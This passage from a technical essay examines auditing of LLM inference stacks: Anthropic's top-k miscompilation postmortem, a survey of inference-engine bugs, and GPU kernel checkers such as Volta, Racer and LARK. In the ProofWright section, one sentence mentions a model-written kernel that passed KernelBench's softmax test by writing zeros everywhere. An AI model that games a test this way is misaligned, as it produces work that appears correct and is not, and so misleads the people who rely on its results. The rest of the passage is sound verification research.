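The history of the top-k miscompilation starts with a different problem. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when the engine should always pick that token. The models computed token probabilities in 16-bit bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that produces TPU instructions, can therefore make some operations faster by running them in 32 bits, and the flag that allows this is on by default. As a result, operations that should have identified the same top token used slightly different numbers, and the token could be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0.

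In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. Believing it had fixed the root cause, it also removed the December workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k search. This search for the most probable tokens is designed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. When compiled for the TPU, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The compiler flag that caused the December fault does not explain this bug.

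The top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after the top-k search and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the code that reproduced the bug on a TPU gave correct results on ordinary processors. An auditor comparing hashes of the model's activations would probably have missed the bug, because the search starts only after the model has computed its scores.

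The fault's sensitivity to debugging tools fits poorly with the definition of a view, which assumes that observing a system leaves it unchanged. Switching on a debugger in effect replaced the faulty system with a different one, so correct behaviour under the debugger was weak evidence of what users were getting.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k search, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

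### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers made spot checks, and each change went to a small group of servers first. None of this caught the degradation. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the score. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits it relied on them too much. A test that bypasses the production router can't detect a routing error. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

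User reports helped less than they should have because each fault had different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Outsiders had much less information. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison) quoted the first public notice, which attributed 56.5 hours of problems with Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the inference stack. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a later notice that gave the affected models and dates but described the causes only as "a bug" and "a separate bug". That notice listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 for what was apparently the top-k fault. Eight days later, the postmortem listed only Haiku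 3.5 as confirmed, so even the provider was unsure which of its models a known fault had affected.

The postmortem also states that Anthropic never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. A customer can't check that from the replies and must rely on Anthropic's own account of its records.

### Disclosures since

In October 2025 OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format, made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. OpenAI also took some older hardware out of service because it did slightly worse on evaluations. The team compared the raw tokens that reached the engine under software versions spanning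 several months. It found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools and concluded that they were harmless.

Codex users who got Korean in an English answer saw much the same symptom as the Claude users who got Thai, but the cause was different. Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters on complex programming tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, openclaweco's second-hand summary of Zhipu's own account, connects these problems with heavy load, which may be a third cause. The symptom alone shows that something is wrong, but not where.

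Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a further round of complaints about Claude, in spring 2026, to three changes in the product around the model, not to inference. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which a broader set of evaluations later linked to a 3 per cent drop in one score. Both changes were deliberate, so a stack that applied them was following its new specification, even though users found the results worse.

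The remaining change was supposed to make Claude Code delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated internal experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. As with the December workaround, unrelated software had hidden a fault from people who could read all the code involved.

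An operator can have full records and still struggle to find a fault. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran a vLLM service on eight rented machines, each with one NVIDIA A100, and collected metrics, logs and request traces. They deliberately introduced four kinds of fault and tried 24 automatic methods for finding the component responsible. Methods that combined several kinds of record did best. The 20 methods that used only metrics worked for only some faults, and the two that followed individual requests largely failed. Part of the difficulty is that many requests share each pass through the model, so one request no longer corresponds to one trace. The methods came from ordinary web services, and better ones may follow.

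### 929 bugs in five engines

Company postmortems describe faults that grew large enough to need an explanation. Liu and colleagues studied a broader sample, drawn from the public bug reports of five open-source engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They started with 2,488 closed reports that had their project's bug label and were filed by 1 December 2024. They then took a random sample for each engine and discarded feature requests, user mistakes and reports with too little information, which left 929 bugs.

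Two of the researchers developed the categories together using half of the bugs, then classified the other half independently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for symptoms and 0.87 for causes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Symptom | All phases | While serving requests |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| Feature not working | 107 | 93 |
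| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Silent error | 12 | 4 |

The counts add up to 932 because a few bugs had more than one symptom. About 35 per cent of them are not crashes. This rises to 45 per cent among bugs that appear while the engine is serving requests, because nearly all installation failures are crashes. Wrong answers are a particular problem for monitoring. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that the software that passes requests to a provider logs a degraded answer as a success.

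In 102 cases, the unexpected output was text from the model. The text was garbled in 37 cases, was incoherent in 20, had the wrong length in 15 and contained repeated strings in 13. A careful reader could notice all of these problems from the text alone. In the other 17 cases, the text changed with the optimisation or machine even with all randomness switched off. A user can discover that only by comparing two runs, and some of these reports may not describe faults, because benign numerical noise can also change the text.

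Liu and colleagues sort the causes into 28 types in five groups. Errors in the engine's own functions are the largest group, at 41 per cent, and the most common type among them is an incorrectly implemented algorithm, with 184 cases. Environment problems, such as an unsupported chip or an incompatible library version, make up 29 per cent, and configuration problems 23 per cent. Input and output handling and resource management account for about 4 per cent each.

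Some of the bugs depend on conditions like those in the toy example. In llama.cpp, concurrent requests shared a variable that belonged to the sampling method, so one request could interfere with another. In vLLM, machines that each ran part of a model failed to synchronise the state of their random-number generators.

The 12 silent errors are almost certainly an undercount, because the sample includes only bugs that someone noticed and reported, and whose reports were later closed. In one of the 12, a llama.cpp tool turned a damaged model file into a normal-looking one without warning. The survey also doesn't show how many replies any of these bugs spoiled, and Liu and colleagues had to exclude closed engines, whose bug reports are not public.

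### The argument from hidden components

Cases like these suggest a general argument against auditing from a partial view:

1. A fault can lie in a part that the auditor can't see.
2. A fault can appear only under conditions that the auditor can't see or control.
3. Parts that each do what their documentation promises can still fail together.
4. So no view short of the whole stack is enough to show that the stack is correct.

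There is good evidence that faults can lie in hidden parts. The top-k bug was in a compiler, below the code that Anthropic had written. Karatzas (2026), an engineer at AMD, fixed a fault that made one family of models give wrong output in vLLM on AMD's chips. An automated reviewer's summary of the fix attributes the fault to matrix multiplication in ROCm, AMD's GPU software, which mishandled inputs not stored contiguously in memory. Wide use of closed libraries makes a hidden fault less likely, because serious faults tend to come to light soon when there are many users. But the top-k bug stayed hidden until one customer changed its sampling code, and no survey has measured how many other hidden faults remain.

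The claim about hidden conditions is also true, but it matters more for some conditions than for others. An auditor who can send several prompts at once has some control over batch size, and there are few enough possible sizes to test them all. A provider could also fix the batch size, though this would slow inference. Nobody can test everything a GPU's memory might have held earlier, so the code has to remove that condition by clearing the memory or filling it completely.

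The dropped token of December 2024 is the clearest evidence that steps can each be correct and still fail in combination. Anthropic first treated it as a compiler bug and later concluded that the compiler had done what its flag allows. A simplified version, using the three-token example from earlier, shows how this can happen. Token B has the highest probability, 0.4696. Suppose one step finds this maximum in 32 bits, and the next keeps every token whose bf16 probability is at least as high. In bf16, 0.4696 rounds down to 0.46875, which is below the maximum, so the engine discards B even though both steps are accurate to their stated precision.

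A reader could fairly object that the documentation was incomplete. The sampling code needed both steps to use the same precision, and nothing enforced this. If every part came with a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, a reader could compare the contracts of two connected parts and see that they don't fit. The premise therefore holds for documentation as it is usually written, but it would not hold for complete contracts that every part meets.

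The conclusion is stronger than these premises support. They do show that an auditor who makes no assumptions can't establish correctness for every prompt under every condition. This holds even without a hidden compiler, because for any finite list of tests, one can imagine an engine that passes them all and fails on some other prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of just ten tokens, so the tests will always cover a tiny fraction. But the same reasoning would rule out trusting a pocket calculator, since nobody has tested one on every pair of eight-digit numbers. People trust calculators because they have reason to assume that the same circuits handle every pair. The disagreement is about which assumptions an auditor of an inference stack has reason to make, and there are fewer of them when the provider may misreport.

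Seeing the whole stack also settles less in practice than it does by the definition. No two different systems would look the same in a full view, but an auditor can tell them apart only by drawing every consequence from the evidence, and the definition ignores the effort that takes. The engineers who reviewed the Claude Code change had the faulty code in front of them and didn't see the fault.

An auditor does not always need to see the whole stack. Some results, such as those of a top-k search, are easy to check without reading the program that produced them. Suppose the auditor has the scores of all the tokens and the list of *k* tokens that the search returned. The list is right if it has *k* different entries and no token outside it scores higher than any token in it. Checking this takes one pass through the scores. Given the scores and the list, the compiler and the batch size make no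 difference to whether this particular search was right. The auditor has to run the check on a trusted machine, with the same scores that the engine used. The check does not show whether those scores were correct.

A partial view could also have answered narrower questions about the other two Claude faults. A reliable record of which server handled each request, together with that server's context setting, would have exposed the routing error without access to the model. A filter for unexpected scripts would have caught the Thai and Chinese characters, though not the syntax errors. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

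## Proofs about the visible code and the assumptions they need

Checking a top-k list covers only that list. To cover future requests, an auditor has to reason about the code itself, which is possible only for code the auditor can inspect. Auditors usually handle the rest by writing a contract for each closed component and proving that the visible code is correct if every closed component meets its contract.

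### The assume-guarantee rule

The rule behind this method is short:

- If component *M*<sub>1</sub> guarantees *G* whenever *A* holds,
- and component *M*<sub>2</sub> guarantees *A*,
- then *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> together guarantee *G*.

Attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, makes a convenient example. It takes three matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and computes softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*)*V*, where *d* is the number of columns in *Q*. Suppose an auditor can read a routine that does this in four steps:

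1. Call a closed library to multiply *Q* by *K*<sup>T</sup>.
2. Divide every entry by √*d*.
3. Apply the softmax to each row, which gives a matrix *P*.
4. Call the library again to multiply *P* by *V*.

*M*<sub>1</sub> is the visible routine and *M*<sub>2</sub> is the library. Let *A* be the statement that, for any two matrices of matching shape, the library returns their product and changes no other memory. Let *G* be the statement that the routine returns softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*)*V*. If *A* holds, step 1 produces *QK*<sup>T</sup>. The auditor can read steps 2 and 3 and confirm that they turn it into *P*. Step 4 then returns *PV*, again by *A*, so *G* holds. The condition about other memory matters because *V* must be intact when step 4 reads it.

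The auditor still has to show that the library guarantees *A*, which requires the library's code, because tests could refute *A* but not prove it. The auditor has therefore proved only that the routine is correct if the library is. If the library returned wrong products for matrices with 129 rows, the proof would remain valid but the attention output would be wrong.

A conditional result is still useful because it rules out mistakes in the order of the steps, the scaling and the softmax. It also replaces a vague worry about hidden code with a precise statement that someone can test.

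The statement has to be chosen with care, however. As written, *A* is false for every GPU library, because they all round. A proof that rests on a false assumption establishes nothing about the real system. One repair is to read both *A* and *G* as statements about exact arithmetic, which is an idealisation. Another is to put error bounds into the contract. Suppose the library's errors leave every scaled score within ε of its true value, and every entry of the second product within δ of the exact product of the matrices it received. By the softmax bound given earlier, each weight in *P* then changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε). If *v* is the largest absolute value in *V*, no output entry can be wrong by more than

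(exp(2ε) − 1) × *v* + δ,

apart from the rounding in steps 2 and 3, which the auditor can bound from the code. With ε at 0.001, the first term is about 0.2 per cent of *v*.

### Assumptions that run in a circle

In practice, the two sides of a contract usually depend on each other. A matrix library, for example, guarantees a correct product only if the caller passes valid addresses and the right dimensions. Showing that *M*<sub>1</sub> behaves correctly if *M*<sub>2</sub> does, and that *M*<sub>2</sub> behaves correctly if *M*<sub>1</sub> does, doesn't prove that both behave correctly.

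Suppose two routines each pass on whatever number they receive. Both meet the contract "if all inputs are finite, all outputs are finite". If they are connected in a loop that already contains a NaN, the NaN circulates forever, and neither routine sends finite numbers even though both still meet the contract.

The argument becomes valid when it has a starting point and an order in time. If the first number in the loop is finite and each output depends only on earlier inputs, then every later number is finite by induction. This works for promises that nothing has gone wrong so far, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. For example, two programs that each reply only after the other has replied will wait forever without breaking their contracts.

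The key-value cache creates a loop of this kind in inference. Attention for a new token is correct only if the cached entries for earlier tokens are correct, and most of those entries came from earlier attention steps. Induction over the tokens and layers resolves this circularity when the cache starts empty. When vLLM reuses blocks from an earlier request, the cache doesn't start empty, so the proof must also cover the request that filled those blocks and show that nothing has overwritten them since.

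### How an equivalence checker works

The attention routine above is simple enough to prove by hand, but an optimised kernel has hundreds of threads sharing memory and is too complex for that. An equivalence checker automates the proof by comparing the optimised kernel with a plain one that people can read. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, which it describes as the first such checker for GPU kernels.

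Volta takes two kernels in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate language, along with the number of threads and the sizes and locations of the tensors. It fills the input tensors with symbols instead of numbers and simulates both kernels, so that every output cell ends up holding a formula in those symbols. It then checks that the two kernels' formulas agree cell by cell.

Take a softmax over three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*. The plain kernel's first output is

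*e<sup>a</sup>* / (*e<sup>a</sup>* + *e<sup>b</sup>* + *e<sup>c</sup>*).

FlashAttention uses a faster method that reads the inputs one by one, keeps a running maximum, and rescales its running sum whenever the maximum rises. With *m* = max(*a*, *b*) and *n* = max(*m*, *c*), its first output is

*e<sup>a−n</sup>* / ((*e<sup>a−m</sup>* + *e<sup>b−m</sup>*) × *e<sup>m−n</sup>* + *e<sup>c−n</sup>*).

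Multiplying out the denominator removes *m* and leaves *e<sup>−n</sup>*(*e<sup>a</sup>* + *e<sup>b</sup>* + *e<sup>c</sup>*). The factor *e<sup>−n</sup>* then cancels against the numerator, so the two formulas are the same. Volta shows this by rewriting both formulas into a standard form.

Parallel threads complicate the simulation because a GPU can run them in a huge number of orders. Threads are grouped into blocks, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory and can wait for one another at a barrier. Volta runs one thread until it reaches a barrier or finishes, then runs the next, and records every memory read and write. If two threads access the same location with no barrier between them, and at least one writes to it, Volta reports a data race. In the plain softmax, for example, each thread stores one exponential in shared memory, waits at a barrier, then adds up all the stored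 values. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read thread 1's slot before thread 1 had filled it. Volta also reports a deadlock if every thread is stuck waiting.

Volta needs to try only one order. If that order produces no race and no deadlock, every other order ends with the same formulas, a property called confluence. Driscoll and colleagues checked the proof of this property in Agda, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

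The method is sound, meaning that if Volta accepts two kernels, they compute the same function of the real numbers under every thread order. It is also complete, meaning that if Volta finds two formulas different, some real input makes the outputs differ. Both results apply to what Driscoll and colleagues call structured CTAs (cooperative thread arrays, NVIDIA's term for thread blocks). In a structured CTA, the number of threads, the tensor sizes, every branch and every memory address are fixed before the kernel reads any data. Completeness also requires the formulas to be sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials. The proof uses the fact that among several different exponentials, one eventually outgrows the rest, so they can't cancel each other out and Volta only has to compare the polynomials that multiply them.

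These conditions exclude some important code. Top-k kernels branch on the data, so Volta rejects them, although a top-k search caused one of the faults in Claude. Volta doesn't support square roots either, which a language model's normalisation layers need. The completeness proof doesn't cover maxima or an exponential inside another exponential, though the program handles common cases. Volta compares only the first thread block of each kernel, so a verdict on the whole kernel also requires assuming that the other blocks behave the same way.

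Within these limits, Volta worked on kernels produced by people, AI models and compilers. An NVIDIA tutorial gives seven successively faster ways to add up 128 numbers. Volta proved the first four equivalent and rejected the other three for data races. Those three rely on threads in a group of 32 running in step, which NVIDIA's newer software no longer guarantees, so they could easily have passed tests on an older system. Volta also proved equivalence for seven matrix multiplications from another tutorial, three FlashAttention kernels, a convolution that an AI model had optimised over 13 rounds, and three matrix multiplications written by Anthropic's Claude Code. Each FlashAttention comparison took about two and a half minutes. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, failed on the same formulas.

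The FlashAttention kernels do their own multiplication, so Volta could verify the whole calculation. The four-step routine above would still depend on *A*, because Volta needs the PTX of everything it checks.

### Whole launches and asynchronous hardware

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) extends the approach from one thread block to all the blocks a kernel launches, and to several launches in a row. Its tool, Racer, also simulates PTX with symbols. Given two kernels, it returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" (with an input on which their outputs differ), or "unknown".

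A known vLLM fault shows how such an input arises. Rotary embedding, which encodes each token's position, rotates pairs of numbers. For one type of model, vLLM paired the wrong numbers. With four numbers *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>3</sub>, the correct first output is *cx*<sub>0</sub> − *sx*<sub>1</sub>, where *c* and *s* are the cosine and sine of the rotation, but the faulty kernel produced *cx*<sub>0</sub> − *sx*<sub>2</sub>. The outputs differ by *s*(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), which equals 1 when *s* and *x*<sub>1</sub> are 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0, and this proves the fault.

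Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories. It proved 1,698 of them equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration, rejected 499 because they used unsupported features, and timed out on 14. The remaining 197 produced warnings or undecided results that needed further examination. They found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Fixes, acknowledgements or independent checks have since confirmed 41 of the new bugs.

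The proofs vary in strength because their references do. Some proofs compare a kernel with an independent implementation, others with a simple version that an AI agent drafted, and some with the same kernel in another configuration. This last kind would not reveal a mistake common to both configurations.

Volta found only 9 of the 82 bugs. In 41 cases it met an instruction that it doesn't support, and in three others the two kernels divided the work differently between thread blocks. The comparison favours Racer, since Racer's own study found these bugs, but it still shows how much production code falls outside Volta's class.

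Recent GPUs add another difficulty because a thread can start a copy or a matrix multiplication on a specialised unit and carry on before the unit has finished. A barrier then has to track the unfinished work as well as the threads. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for these kernels and gives an example in which a barrier can open too early. The barrier counts the bytes still to arrive. A thread adds 16,384 bytes to the count, starts a copy of that size, then adds another 16,384 bytes for a second copy. The result is correct if the thread makes the second addition before the first copy finishes. Otherwise the count falls to zero, the barrier opens, and the multiplication reads a tile that hasn't arrived.

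SentryWard simulates the kernel once and records which round of each barrier every update belongs to. It then checks that no possible order could assign the updates to different rounds. It uses this result to derive a single graph of which operations must happen before others, and uses the graph to rule out races and the premature release of memory. It then compares the output formulas with a PyTorch reference. SentryWard verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, and flagged 64 for possible problems. Its findings led to fixes in vLLM, FlashInfer, FlashMLA and NVIDIA's CUTLASS.

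The proof assumes that each write becomes visible to all threads and units as soon as it executes. Real GPUs can delay this, and programmers insert instructions called fences to control it. SentryWard doesn't check fences, so a kernel that lacks a necessary one could still pass.

### Contracts that AI agents write

Some tools use AI agents to write the contracts or the proofs. In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), a language model adds contracts to CUDA source code, and a program called VerCors checks them. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a memory location and any positive fraction to read it. The permissions for one location never add up to more than 1, so two threads can't write there at the same time. The kernel's contract specifies how the launch divides the permissions among the threads.

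ProofWright verified memory safety and freedom from data races for 74 per cent of the kernels that a language model wrote for the first level of KernelBench. These safety properties don't show that the result is right. The kernel that passed KernelBench's softmax test by writing zeros everywhere could have them too. ProofWright proved agreement with the PyTorch specification for only 14 per cent of the kernels, all of which treat each element separately. According to Vu and Tan, those proofs depend on a translation from the mathematical specification into VerCors contracts, which people had to check by hand.

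VerCors rejects a contract that the code doesn't satisfy, which protects against many of the language model's mistakes. But a contract can assume too much. If it requires the input length to be a multiple of 4, VerCors may verify a kernel that is safe only when callers pass such lengths.

In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write full proofs that a kernel matches a PyTorch program, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects them. LARK works on PTX, CUDA and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Each proof comes with a list of its premises, so the result has the form of the assume-guarantee rule. The kernel matches the specification if the GPU behaves as modeled and the calling program supplies the tensors in the stated layout. Zhang and colleagues tested their definition of each GPU operation against a real chip on random inputs. Like the closed library in the attention example,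 the hardware has a contract that the proof depends on and that only tests support.

The model GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of 12 single-operation tasks in PTX, using an average of about 315 million input tokens per proof. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed all five harder tasks. LARK rejected all 42 faulty kernels that Zhang and colleagues created, each by making a single change to a verified kernel.

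LARK verified nine of ten production kernels from libraries such as vLLM and SGLang, but only after Zhang and colleagues had adapted them. Nine of the ten adaptations changed the kernel's meaning, for instance by reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. Index width caused the vLLM overflow at 129 sequences, so a theorem about an adapted kernel doesn't necessarily hold for the original. LARK rejected the tenth kernel for a data race, which was harmless because the program discarded the value it read.

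LARK's model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so its proofs don't rule out writes beyond the end of a buffer. Racer found six such bugs, including a kernel that filled 64 output cells correctly and then wrote 4,032 more values past the end.

### Real numbers or floating-point numbers

| Tool | Code it checks | What it proves | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | PTX | No races or deadlocks; same function as a reference kernel, for one thread block at fixed sizes | Exact real numbers |
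| Racer | PTX, compiled from CUDA or Triton where needed | Same function as a reference program, for whole launches at fixed sizes | Exact real numbers |
| SentryWard | PTX | Correct synchronisation, no races, safe release of memory, and same function as PyTorch, at fixed sizes | Exact real numbers |
| ProofWright | CUDA source | Memory safety and no races; same function as PyTorch for some element-wise kernels | The safety proofs concern memory accesses, not rounding |
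| LARK | PTX, CUDA, HIP | No races; same function as PyTorch | Exact real numbers |

Volta, Racer, SentryWard and LARK therefore prove formula agreement but none of the other four standards. A kernel with a sound proof can still fail a tolerance test, as the Kuiper kernel did. Driscoll and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a checker that followed floating-point rules would reject most optimised kernels, since optimisation nearly always changes the order of additions. Bounding the worst-case error is possible, but they argue that contrived inputs make such bounds too large to be informative.

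Exact arithmetic can also catch bugs that tests miss, because the comparison has no rounding error and so needs no tolerance. FlagGems, a library of kernels written in Triton, stores *r* = 1/√(*var* + ε) and later needs the variance back, which is 1/*r*² − ε. FlagGems added ε instead of subtracting it, so the result was too large by 2ε, which is small enough to pass an ordinary test. Comparing the exact formulas reveals the error. Racer's study found six bugs that tolerances had masked.

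The same choice hides precision faults. Volta treats a conversion between number formats as leaving the value unchanged, so it would accept the earlier softmax example that rounded its logits to bf16 as equivalent to the 32-bit version. A provider that promised 32-bit arithmetic but used 16-bit could pass the same check. Zhang and colleagues test rounding separately by running the kernel on a GPU, and they report the test's tolerance alongside the theorem.

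### Checking one compiler run

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler preserves the program's meaning. Engineers can prove that a compiler does this for every program, but they need the compiler's source code and a lot of time. Translation validation is more modest and checks one compilation at a time. A validator tries to prove that the compiler's input and output programs compute the same function. Alive2, which Vu and Tan cite, does this within fixed bounds for LLVM, an open-source compiler framework.

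The compiler can remain closed, and it can even have bugs that affect other programs, because the proof concerns only this input and this output. But every new version of the code or the compiler needs a new proof. The auditor must also be able to read both programs, and both languages need precise definitions.

Driscoll and colleagues used TileLang, a compiler that turns Python code into GPU kernels, to produce simple and optimised versions of the same matrix multiplication, then proved the versions equivalent. A mismatch would have revealed a compiler bug, but because TileLang produced both versions, a mistake that appeared in both would have gone undetected.

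For NVIDIA hardware, the difficult step is the final translation from PTX to the chip's machine code. PTX is the lowest level that NVIDIA documents, so a validator would first need a reliable account of what the machine instructions do, which reverse-engineering tools such as CuLifter partly supply. When the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition, a validator that uses real numbers treats the two versions as equal, but one that compares bits must check whether the specification permits the merge.

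### What stays in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the assurance to hold. Moving the proof from CUDA source to PTX removes only one component from it.

| Part of the stack | Proof about CUDA source | Proof about PTX |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or reference program | Trusted | Trusted |
| Checking tool and its model of the language | Trusted | Trusted |
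| Compiler from CUDA to PTX | Trusted | Not needed for the checked kernel |
| Compiler from PTX to machine code | Trusted | Trusted |
| Closed libraries that the code calls | Trusted | Trusted |
| Program that launches the kernel | Trusted | Trusted |
| Driver, firmware and chip | Trusted | Trusted |

Volta and Racer don't fully remove the need to trust the CUDA compiler, because they usually compile the reference program as well, often with the same compiler. The same compiler bug could therefore affect both the reference and the optimised kernel. A plain reference gives the compiler fewer chances to go wrong, so this is unlikely but still possible.

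The checking tools also differ in how much trust they require. Volta's Agda proof covers a simplified language, and the tool itself is a separate program that could have bugs. LARK exports each proof so that anyone with Lean can recheck it without running LARK. Users therefore don't have to trust the AI agents that wrote the proof, but they do have to trust the formal version of the PyTorch specification, which an agent also wrote. Zhang and colleagues test that version against PyTorch. They also rely on a general theorem, which they haven't proved in Lean, to extend results about threads running in sequence to threads running at the same time.

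A proof also applies only to a particular file. If the driver compiles the PTX on the provider's machine, the auditor has to trust that compilation as well. If the provider may misreport what it runs, the auditor needs separate evidence that the machine loaded that file.

### Scheduling, routing and configuration

An engine built entirely from verified kernels can still serve wrong answers, because a kernel proof covers only what the kernel does with the inputs it receives.

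The scheduler determines what those inputs look like. Volta, Racer and SentryWard prove their results for fixed tensor sizes, but under continuous batching the sizes change from one pass to the next. If an engine allows up to 8,192 tokens in a pass, it can call the same kernel with 8,192 different row counts, and each would need its own proof or an argument that connects it to the others. A proof at 128 sequences would not have covered the vLLM overflow at 129. The scheduler can also pass the wrong cache blocks to a correct kernel, which would then compute attention over another user's text.

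Routing happens even earlier. Verifying every kernel on every server would not have revealed Anthropic's routing error, because the fault was in the choice of server.

The same applies to configuration, such as the chat template in the Kimi K2 episode. Sampling settings, the choice of weights and the system prompt also reach the kernels as ordinary data, and a kernel proof holds whatever the data are.

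Engineers could write contracts for these parts too. A scheduler's contract might require that each request read only its own cache blocks or blocks with an identical prefix, and a router's contract might require that each request go to a server with the declared context length. Much of this code is open, so an auditor could in principle prove that it meets such contracts. The proof would still have to assume which settings were in force when a particular request arrived, and the auditor would have to take those from the provider's records.

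## Testing components whose code is hidden

An auditor can usually buy or rent copies of the closed components that a proof assumes are correct, feed inputs into them and record the outputs. How much those outputs show about untried inputs depends partly on whether a component stores information from earlier inputs, because if it does, the same input may produce a different output the next time.

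### The cost of one hidden state

Conformance testing compares a machine's responses with those defined in its specification. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently worked out how many tests this takes for a machine with a finite number of internal states.

Many GPU kernels use two buffers so they can fill one while reading the other. Suppose a closed component manages such a pair. The command "swap" switches to the other buffer and reports its number, 0 or 1. The command "reset" returns to buffer 0 and reports 0. The component starts in buffer 0, and the auditor can restart it before each test. After a restart, it always responds to the same commands in the same way.

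The specification has two states. If the auditor knows that the component has at most two as well, three tests settle the matter:

- swap, swap, swap should report 1, 0, 1
- reset, swap should report 0, 1
- swap, reset, swap should report 1, 0, 1

A swap reports 1 only if it started in buffer 0, and 0 only if it started in buffer 1. The last swap in each test therefore shows which buffer the previous command ended in, and the three tests cover both commands in both states.

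Now suppose the component has a third state that the auditor doesn't know about:

| Current state | Swap | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer 0 | Reports 1, moves to buffer 1 | Reports 0, moves to the hidden state |
| Buffer 1 | Reports 0, moves to buffer 0 | Reports 0, moves to buffer 0 |
| Hidden | Reports 1, moves to buffer 0 | Reports 0, stays in the hidden state |

This component passes all three tests. It fails on reset, swap, swap, which should report 0, 1, 0 but reports 0, 1, 1.

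An auditor who allows for three states needs six tests, one of which is the sequence that fails. Allowing for four states takes 12, and each further state doubles the number again, so 40 extra states would take about 3.3 trillion. In general, if the specification has *n* states, the machine has at most *m*, and there are *p* commands, the total length of the tests grows in proportion to

*n*² × *m* × *p*<sup>*m*−*n*+1</sup>.

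No choice of tests avoids the exponential growth in the worst case. The extra states can work like a combination lock, in which each right command moves the machine one step closer to the fault and any wrong command sends it back to the start. The responses look normal until the machine reaches the fault, so the auditor has to try the command sequences one by one.

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) extends this to cases where the auditor has only a property to check, such as "a swap straight after a reset reports 1", and not a complete specification. The method builds a provisional model from the machine's responses, searches the model for a violation and tries any violation on the real machine. If the model contains no violation, the method runs conformance tests to find differences between the model and the machine, and uses each difference to improve the model. Conformance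 testing needs the same bound on the number of states and also takes exponential time. Without a bound, the method can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

The size of a GPU's memory gives no useful bound on the number of states a hidden component can be in. Eighty gigabytes hold 640 billion bits, which can be in 2<sup>640,000,000,000</sup> states. To get a useful bound, the auditor has to know something about the design, for example that an instruction keeps nothing from one call to the next. Such an instruction has only one state, so the auditor only has to cover its inputs. Cankaya tested the GPU instruction that computes powers of two on all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs and recorded each output. Testing every input to an instruction that takes two 32-bit inputs would take about seven months at a trillion tests a second. Even a complete table of outputs would be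 wrong for some calls if the output also depended on something other than the inputs, such as the previous instruction.

Some of the kernel bugs that Vu and Tan collected show how ordinary tests miss hidden state and rare triggers. One kernel adds its partial sums into output memory that was never set to zero. That memory often contains zeros during testing, so the fault appears only later, when another program has left other values there. Another kernel should keep only numbers whose absolute value is greater than a threshold, 0.5 by default, and set the rest to zero. It also keeps numbers exactly equal to the threshold, which random tests rarely include. Vu and Tan estimate that even an ideal tester that compared outputs with a reference could have detected only 47 of their 82 bugs.

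### Checking the answer instead of the program

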